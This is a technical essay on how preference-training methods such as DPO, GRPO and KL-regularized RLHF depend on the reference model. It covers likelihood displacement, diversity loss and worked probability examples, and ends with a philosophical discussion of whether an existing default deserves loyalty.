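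In newer work, *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test data as well as training data, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of it to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Some reports, such as *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, use the term more loosely. In *ACPO*, the implicit reward of preferred responses rises early in DPO training and then declines to about +2, while that of rejected responses falls to −25. If the implicit reward is defined as usual, the positive value means that preferred responses are still more likely than under the reference model, which would not count as displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

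### The same problem in online training

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which might explain why it handles other responses poorly. But a similar problem occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that generates new responses throughout training. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, then raises the probability of those with above-average reward and lowers the probability of the rest.

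In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update on one mathematics question changed the log-probability of its correct responses. They used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight responses per question. For many questions the log-probability barely rose, and for some it fell. It usually rose much more when the update ignored the incorrect responses, which often shared many reasoning steps with the correct ones. But ignoring incorrect responses throughout training lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3%, so penalizing them also helps.

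The effect can be more severe when a model uses external tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a run in which the probability of correct responses dropped sharply after step 120, then gradients exploded and training collapsed. These experiments rewarded answers that a program can check, so they are indirect evidence about preference training. But they show that fresh samples alone do not prevent displacement.

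### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common result in which a model becomes more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum itself often has little diversity, so a loss of variety does not necessarily mean that training failed to reach it.

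Part of their argument concerns responses with equal rewards. By the odds identity, the odds between them stay at the reference value for every β. If the reference model favours one correct solution over another by 12 to 1, so does the optimal policy. Weakening the penalty moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but leaves that 12 to 1 ratio unchanged. When rewards differ, a weak penalty turns small differences into very large odds.

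GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards to remove this inherited preference. They choose a good response that the reference model produces often, then raise the rewards of rarer good responses until each is as likely as the chosen one at the optimum. If the reference model favors the common solution by 12 to 1, the rarer solution needs an extra reward of β · ln 12. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, which suggests that the reference model's ordering of good responses was still affecting the output before the adjustment.

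Diversity can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the optimum. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a policy trained with GRPO and no KL penalty eventually puts all its probability on one answer, even when several are correct, if the learning rate is small enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the KL penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hold back learning when the base model, which serves as the reference, is weak.

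*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that how much a strong KL penalty hurts performance depends on the task. It compares six penalty weights for Qwen2.5-0.5B with an alternative that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On a planning task where the initial model was already diverse, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts under the same penalty, compared with 82% under replay.

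### Telling a binding default from incomplete training

Equal-reward pairs offer a simple test of whether training has reached the optimum, since their odds should not have changed. For other pairs, the odds identity gives how far the odds should have moved. This test requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the reference model and the trained model, the reward used in training, and β.

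The table applies this to A and B, with hypothetical results for the trained model. Negative log-odds mean that B is more likely.

| β | Reference | Optimum | Trained model | Share of movement completed | Why B is still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.48 | −1.48 | −1.48 | 100% | The default |
| 1 | −2.48 | −1.48 | −2.20 | 28% | The default, though training is also incomplete |
| 0.2 | −2.48 | 2.52 | −0.50 | 40% | Incomplete training |

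Ranking accuracy counts all three cases as the same error. Applying the calculation to many pairs that the reference model orders wrongly would show what share stays wrong at the optimum and what share is wrong only because training has not reached the optimum. None of the preference-training experiments above reports this split. Restricting the calculation to unanimous pairs would measure how often absolute Pareto fails because of the default.

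DPO has no separate reward model, so the reward gaps have to be estimated from win rates. Four ratings per pair are too few for this, because they are often unanimous by chance. Suppose 75% of people prefer a response and all four raters happen to choose it. At β = 0.1, counting that vote as odds of 1,000 to 1 adds 69 to the predicted log-odds, while the true preference would add 11.

A model may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. When the first and third responses appear together in 50 comparisons and each of the other two pairs appears in five, DPO gives the best response the lowest probability, 21%. With ten comparisons for each pair, it gets 48%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*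 (2026) directly measures the distance to a target distribution in very small models with eight starting points. Training produced policies much further from the target than others the same models could represent.

Continuing to train at the same β, with enough labels to avoid overfitting, would help distinguish these cases. If the odds reach their predicted value and B still leads, the reference model's preference for B is keeping it ahead. If A overtakes B, the earlier run was incomplete. If the odds level off before reaching the predicted value, the optimizer or the limits of the model are the more likely cause.

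## Who chooses the reference model, and what changes when it is replaced

Suppose the annotators all prefer A, but the model still produces B more than four times as often as A when training reaches its optimum. The reference model's odds of 12 to 1 in favor of B came from the text developers used for pretraining and the demonstrations they chose for SFT, not from a vote. If the developers had made other choices, the same annotators would have ended up with a different model.

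### Whose opinions a reference model carries

A pretrained model reflects its corpus, so its default can be loosely attributed to the people who wrote the text and the engineers who filtered it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models stand in for a population. They had three pretrained models and their post-trained versions each answer 59 questions from a Pew survey on economic opinions, in free text, as if the model were one respondent. They then compared the spread of answers with that of the real respondents. The pretrained models had an average error (total variation distance) of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained versions.

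The pretrained models' answers were closer to the public's, but not very close. Giving every answer an equal chance would have produced an error of 0.27. The pretrained models did clearly better than this baseline on a second measure, which gives credit for landing near the right answer on an ordered scale. The post-trained models' own answers were much more alike, but these models had not lost the knowledge of what the public thinks, since they were mostly better at estimating the survey percentages when asked directly.

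That comparison covers all of post-training, whose effect can depend on the survey. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from pretraining through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to the World Values Survey but seems to have moved them away from two other datasets. Among finished models, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has the highest average agreement with survey opinion, 0.86, but that every model's agreement differs widely between countries.

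The usual reference is an SFT model, so it also reflects the demonstrations its developers chose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular datasets and tracked whether their answers to contested questions supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama-3-3B by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a team could set its model's default stance on immigration without meaning to.

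Preference training on two standard datasets then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, though in one set of results PPO cut the probability of neutral answers on climate change by 0.18. They attribute the small changes mainly to the data, in which preferred and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed in style.

Pretraining may already set the direction of a model's opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the data behind three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data for OLMo 3, and 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data. Across eight policy issues, OLMo 3's stances correlated with those in its training data at about 0.91 after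 pretraining and 0.96 after SFT. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the stances. The direction was the same at every stage, so SFT may have strengthened existing leanings.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. They behaved much alike on tests of refusals, unsafe responses, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it holds for other model families. For Gemini, at least, the people who assemble the SFT data have a great deal of influence over the behaviour that users see.

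### The same annotators with another default

We can isolate the effect of such choices by swapping the reference probabilities of A and B. The annotators still rank A over B over C, the rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, and β is still 1. Only the SFT data differ, so the reference model now usually gives the clear, direct answer.

| | Original reference | A and B exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model (A, B, C) | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |
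| Optimal policy (A, B, C) | 0.157, 0.694, 0.149 | 0.901, 0.028, 0.071 |
| Average reward | 1.008 | 1.830 |
| KL from reference | 0.154 | 0.237 |

This change of reference model multiplies the odds of A against B by 144, whatever the value of β. For a change in annotator preferences to have the same effect at β = 1, A's lead in reward would have to grow from one point to almost six, meaning annotators would choose A over B 99.7% of the time instead of 73%.

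Absolute Pareto still fails, but for a different pair, B and C. Every annotator prefers B to C, yet C is now more than twice as likely as B, because the new reference model makes C seven times as likely as B. B would overtake C only if β were below about 0.51. Users would hardly notice this violation, since A makes up 90% of the output. The number of axiom violations is therefore a poor measure of how much a default harms the annotators.

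### How the reference model shapes the comparisons

The reference model can also influence the reward, because developers commonly draw the responses for comparison from it. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines preference data this way. The Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues define it, averages over the comparison responses. When these come from the reference model, a response gains more from beating the model's common answers than from beating its rare ones.

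How often each pair appears in the data matters when annotators disagree in ways that a single scale cannot represent. It has no effect when the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly, because the true rewards then match the win rate of every pair and the fit recovers them given enough data. It also cannot reverse a unanimous preference when the reward is unrestricted.

The colour example has this kind of disagreement. Sixty percent of annotators rank B (blue) over R (red) over G (green), and 40% rank R over G over B. Two reference models each make R and B equally likely, but the first produces G 10% of the time and the second 40%. Developers draw comparisons from each model, fit an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward and train with β = 1.

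| | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model (R, B, G) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Reward of R minus reward of B | −0.21 | 0.47 |
| Optimal policy (R, B, G) | 0.44, 0.54, 0.03 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.14 |

Frequent comparisons with G help R, so whether R ranks above B depends on how often the reference model produces G, a colour that is nobody's first choice.

Sampling also determines which responses annotators judge. If developers drew 10,000 pairs from the original three-response reference model, about 4,200 would compare B with C, 600 would compare A with B, and 350 would compare A with C. The rest would contain the same response twice. An excellent answer that the model gives once in a million times would probably never appear, so the reward model would have to estimate its reward by generalizing from other answers. Drawing responses from several other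 models would reduce the reference model's influence on what annotators judge, but it would also create the kind of mismatch between comparisons and reference model that produces the worst distortion results for RLHF.

### Updating the reference model

Developers can also replace the reference model during training. Suppose they train to the optimum, make the result the new reference model, and repeat with the same reward. The first round gives π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second multiplies by the same exponential again, so after k rounds

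π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(k · r(y)/β).

This is the optimal policy for a single round with penalty weight β/k. In the original example with β = 1, B still has the highest probability after two rounds. After the third, A has the highest at 0.619, with B at 0.370 and C at 0.011.

The change in each round looks small because the penalty measures only the distance from the latest reference model. The first three rounds have divergences of about 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14, which add up to 0.45, but the final policy's divergence from the original reference model is 1.34. A developer who reports the penalty for each round could therefore mislead readers about how far the model has moved.

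The original reference model's influence fades only where rewards differ. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds after any number of rounds, and a response that starts with zero probability never appears. Repeatedly updating the reference model also weakens the protection against errors in the reward. In the earlier example with nonsense, the mistaken reward had almost no effect at β = 1, but after five rounds at that weight the nonsense would make up 98% of the output. IPO also loses its fixed limit, since k rounds with the same Borda scores can multiply the odds by up to e^(k/τ).

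Collecting new comparisons between rounds can correct some errors, but it may also change the reward when annotators disagree. After one round starting from the second colour model, G's share falls from 40% to 14%. R and B have equal Borda scores when G's share is 20%, so below that level a reward fitted to new samples would favour B over R, whereas the first round favoured R.

There is less evidence on replacing the reference model in practice than there is theory about it. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) cites work by Gorbatovski and colleagues from the same year, which found that updating the reference model improves DPO's performance.

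### Several reference models at once

If no single default has a strong claim, developers could use several. *Theoretical Analysis* considers a reward with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference model π_i, with weights α_i that add up to one. Since

Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ π_i) = E_π[log π(y) − Σ_i α_i · log π_i(y)],

the penalties together act like a single penalty toward the weighted geometric mean of the reference models, rescaled to sum to one. The optimal policy is that mean multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and rescaled again. Earlier work had solved only an approximation to this problem.

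A geometric mean of reference models favours responses that have substantial probability under all of them. Combining the original and exchanged reference models with equal weights gives A and B about 0.249 each and C 0.503. C comes first because both models give it 35%, while A and B are each rare under one of the models. Training from this combined reference at β = 1 gives A 0.609, B 0.224 and C 0.167.

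If any one reference model gives response A zero probability, the combined model does too, however small that model's weight and however much the annotators like A. If the probability is tiny but not zero, the combined model can still produce A, but A's score falls by an amount that depends on the model's weight. For example, if a model with a weight of 1/2 gives A a probability of 10^(−20), A's combined score is 10^10 times lower than if that model gave A a probability of one.

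*Theoretical Analysis* also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so that it averages over responses from the reference models. The combined reference is then the ordinary weighted average, which includes every response that any of the models can produce. For the same two models it is 0.325, 0.325 and 0.350. The optimal policy takes a different form,

π(y) = β · π_avg(y) / (c − r(y)),

where π_avg is the average and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 it gives A 0.644, B 0.216 and C 0.140. Relative Pareto still holds, since a higher reward makes the denominator smaller. In both versions somebody has to choose which models to include and how much each one counts.

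### Experiments with other penalties and other defaults

Liu and colleagues varied both β and the reference model in DPO. They trained two SFT models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on UltraFeedback. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and are adjusted for length. The results below are for Mistral 7B, with its SFT version as the reference model.

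| β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% |

Weakening the penalty let the model put more pairs in the labelled order, as the odds identity predicts, but below β = 0.01 its answers got worse. Tulu 2 peaked at β = 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005. Liu and colleagues found that a weak penalty changes the probabilities of a few tokens enormously. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, which helps to explain why Mistral's answers grew from 205 to 359 tokens on average at β = 0.01. The best-scoring model still had about 40% of the pairs in the wrong order. On these data, a developer who wanted to correct more of the reference model's mistakes would have had to accept worse answers.

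They then trained the same models with stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best score across the β values they tried.

| Reference model | Training Mistral 7B | Training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own SFT version | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it was related to the model being trained. Mistral 7B did best with another Mistral model, and Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored below the 8.50 it had before any DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar architecture or pretraining data makes two models compatible, but two pairs of models are weak evidence.

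With these well-matched references, the best β was 1, at least 50 times the best value when the reference was the model's own SFT version. A strong penalty makes sense when the reference model is better than the model being trained, because the exact DPO solution depends on the reference model and not on where training starts. Some of the gain may be imitation, since Mistral 7B Instruct scored 20.55 by itself, slightly more than the model trained against it. Developers who use another company's model as a reference also adopt that company's decisions about its demonstrations.

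In later experiments, Bhatia and colleagues made the preference data clearly favour one side of an issue by generating pairs of opposing responses and labelling one side as preferred. With PPO, Llama-3-3B barely moved from its SFT stance on immigration, though a smaller β allowed larger changes. DPO strongly reinforced a stance the SFT model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way toward a stance it rarely took.

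The odds identity predicts this last difference. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by nine, a stance that starts at 60% ends at 93%, while one that starts at 10% reaches only 50%. But other parts of a training method can also limit how far a model moves. SimPO has no reference term, yet it moved the model less than DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's updates, which fade once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

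### Whether an existing default deserves loyalty

Philosophers disagree about whether there is reason to keep something because it already exists. Their arguments are about human choices, so applying them to reference models is an interpretation.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with very reliable service and 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service preferred what they already had. Only 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

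Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would be good. Those who say no must believe that the present level is close to the best one. According to the rationale quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, this would be a surprising coincidence when a quantity can take many values and few of them are even locally best. Those who believe it should therefore give a reason, and sometimes they can.

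For the reference model, the quantity could be the odds of B against A, which are 12 to 1. Raising them to 24 to 1 would make the annotators worse off and lowering them to 6 to 1 would make them better off, so 12 to 1 is not a local optimum by the annotators' ranking. These odds are not arbitrary, because training fitted them to predict text and demonstrations, but the most common answer in that data need not be the best one.

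A better answer is that engineers have tested the reference model. Those tests become less informative as a model moves away from it in either direction, so both directions could be worse. This meets Bostrom and Ord's challenge, but it does not make the original odds special. If engineers had tested the exchanged model as thoroughly, they would have the same reason to stay near it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen is the main opponent of this way of thinking. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relation to it, and in either case a better substitute is not enough. Cohen also suggests that some things must be accepted as given. The bias is not absolute, as *Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical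 Reviews, stresses in its account of the essay.

Bostrom and Ord describe the mistake of wrongly judging the status quo to be better. Cohen's position does not depend on this mistake, because he can admit that the replacement is better and still want to keep the original. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) therefore ask, in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, whether his view gives opponents of human enhancement a new argument.

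Others think that ordinary reasons can explain much of the preference for keeping what already exists. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who judges actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting properties such as historical significance as valuable in themselves, though it allows that there may still be stronger reason to preserve such things than to create more of them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points instead to people's attachment to things that are part of their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and to the pain of losing them. Bostrom and Ord also allow for attachment, noting that students who refused to trade a mug they had just received may have grown fond of it, and that people's feelings about a change are among its consequences.

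Cohen's defence fits reference models badly. Training a new policy does not destroy the old one, because developers can keep its weights. An SFT model that never left the laboratory has no users to miss it, and developers who can choose among several reference models hardly have to accept theirs as given. The defence also covers only things that have value. B is a serviceable answer and might qualify, but C misses the point, and the KL penalty protects C's 35% in the same way as B's 60%.

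The case for staying close to the reference model is stronger when people already use that model. Regular users may be attached to the way it responds or have built their work around how it behaves, and Quigley's argument would then give developers a reason to change it slowly. The KL penalty would serve those users imperfectly, since it preserves what the old model did often, whether or not anyone liked it.
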